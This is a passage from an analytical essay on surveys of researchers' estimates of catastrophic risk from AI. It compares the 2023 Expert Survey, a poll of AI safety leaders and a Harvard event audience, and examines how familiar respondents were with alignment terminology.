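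| Respondents | Share giving "extremely bad" at least 5% |
|---|---|
| All | 57.8% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Started a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 5 years in current field | 54.4% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Answers varied more with years in the field than with citations. AI Impacts concludes that seniority had little effect, but only 48% of respondents with at least 20 years' experience gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance, so that group's median must be below 5%. The table doesn't include the size of each group. If this one had 150 people, the standard error would be about 4 points, and chance would be unlikely to explain the 10-point gap. Researchers may become less worried with experience, or those who entered the field recently may have been more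 worried from the start.

### Two groups with much higher estimates

Two groups answered similar questions in early 2026 and gave far higher probabilities. One was a group of 59 leaders and prominent thinkers in AI safety and existential risk, who answered in February before attending a summit. The other was the audience at a Harvard book event in March, which Kestin and Soares (2026) describe in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

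| | Expert Survey, general version (2023) | AI safety leaders | Harvard audience, before the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 1,321 | 59 | 89 |
| Median | 5% | 25% | 40–60% band |
| Mean | 16.2% | 34.1% | 50.5% |
| Cause | AI | Any | AI |
| Time limit | None | 2100 | None |
| Added assumption | None | None | AI companies proceed largely unimpeded |

#### The AI safety leaders

The lowest answer among the 59 leaders was 5%, the same as the median researcher's. The leaders know the arguments about AI risk unusually well, but many chose this work because those arguments had convinced them. The figures also include only people who agreed to make their answers public.

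The leaders' question was about "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" from any cause, so a nuclear war could count. It also left out the requirement that disempowerment be about as severe as extinction. Both changes would tend to raise the answers, while the 2100 deadline would tend to lower them.

Even these specialists disagreed about what the outcome included. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another wouldn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Nobody can therefore tell how much of the leaders' 25%, or of the researchers' 5%, is for extinction.

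#### The Harvard audience

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at the Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put questions and counterarguments to him. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title are unlikely to represent the public, let alone AI researchers.

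The wording could also have raised their answers. Someone who expects governments to prevent a disaster might normally answer 5%, but give 40% when told to assume that companies will proceed largely unimpeded. Respondents also had to choose one of seven bands, and someone with no idea what to expect could easily have picked the middle one (40–60%), labelled "roughly a coin flip".

After about an hour of discussion, the median moved up to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people with little previous knowledge, nine chose a higher band and none chose a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two chose a lower band and none chose a higher one. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

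The newcomers' shift also suggests that the estimates of Expert Survey respondents who had thought little about the subject may be the easiest to change.

Other comparisons between surveys have the same problems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favor slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 Expert Survey, 35% preferred slower progress. Opinion may well have changed in three years, but differences in the questions and in who answered could also explain part of the gap.

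### Whether machine learning expertise helps in judging severity

Even a perfectly representative sample would show only what machine learning researchers believe. Their training should help them judge what future AI systems will be able to do. It helps much less with judging whether a catastrophe would be survivable or permanent, which depends on questions such as whether an engineered virus could reach every remote island, or whether people could ever overthrow a dictatorship that used AI to watch them.

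Grace and colleagues similarly write that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting, and may lack knowledge of the non-technical factors that will shape AI's future. They also note that the answers differ too widely for many of them to be close to the truth. The average of many poor guesses can still be fairly accurate, but only if the errors largely cancel out. If most researchers underestimate how well societies recover from disasters, surveying more of them won't correct the average.

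Dietterich doubts that most respondents carry out a careful risk analysis, and AI Impacts doesn't require them to justify their numbers. Many may not even know the standard arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors from the NeurIPS conference, and got 111 responses. These are the shares who had never heard of a term or had *only* heard of it:

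| Term | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI systems that become more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same things, such as their own survival | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

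Only 21% of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. In his abstract, Field mistakenly gives this as the share who had heard of it.

However, people can understand an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what "instrumental convergence" means. 43% were just as unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", a basic concept in machine learning theory. About half of the respondents to the 2023 Expert Survey had seen the idea of instrumental convergence in Russell's argument before they reached the direct questions.

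Field found that people who were more familiar with the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but familiarity accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion (correlation −0.23). Some of the correlation may come from the ten or so AI safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through a fellowship program.

All four terms concern how AI systems might behave or what people should want from them. Knowing them would help someone judge whether AI might escape human control, but would be little help in judging how many people would die or whether the survivors could rebuild.
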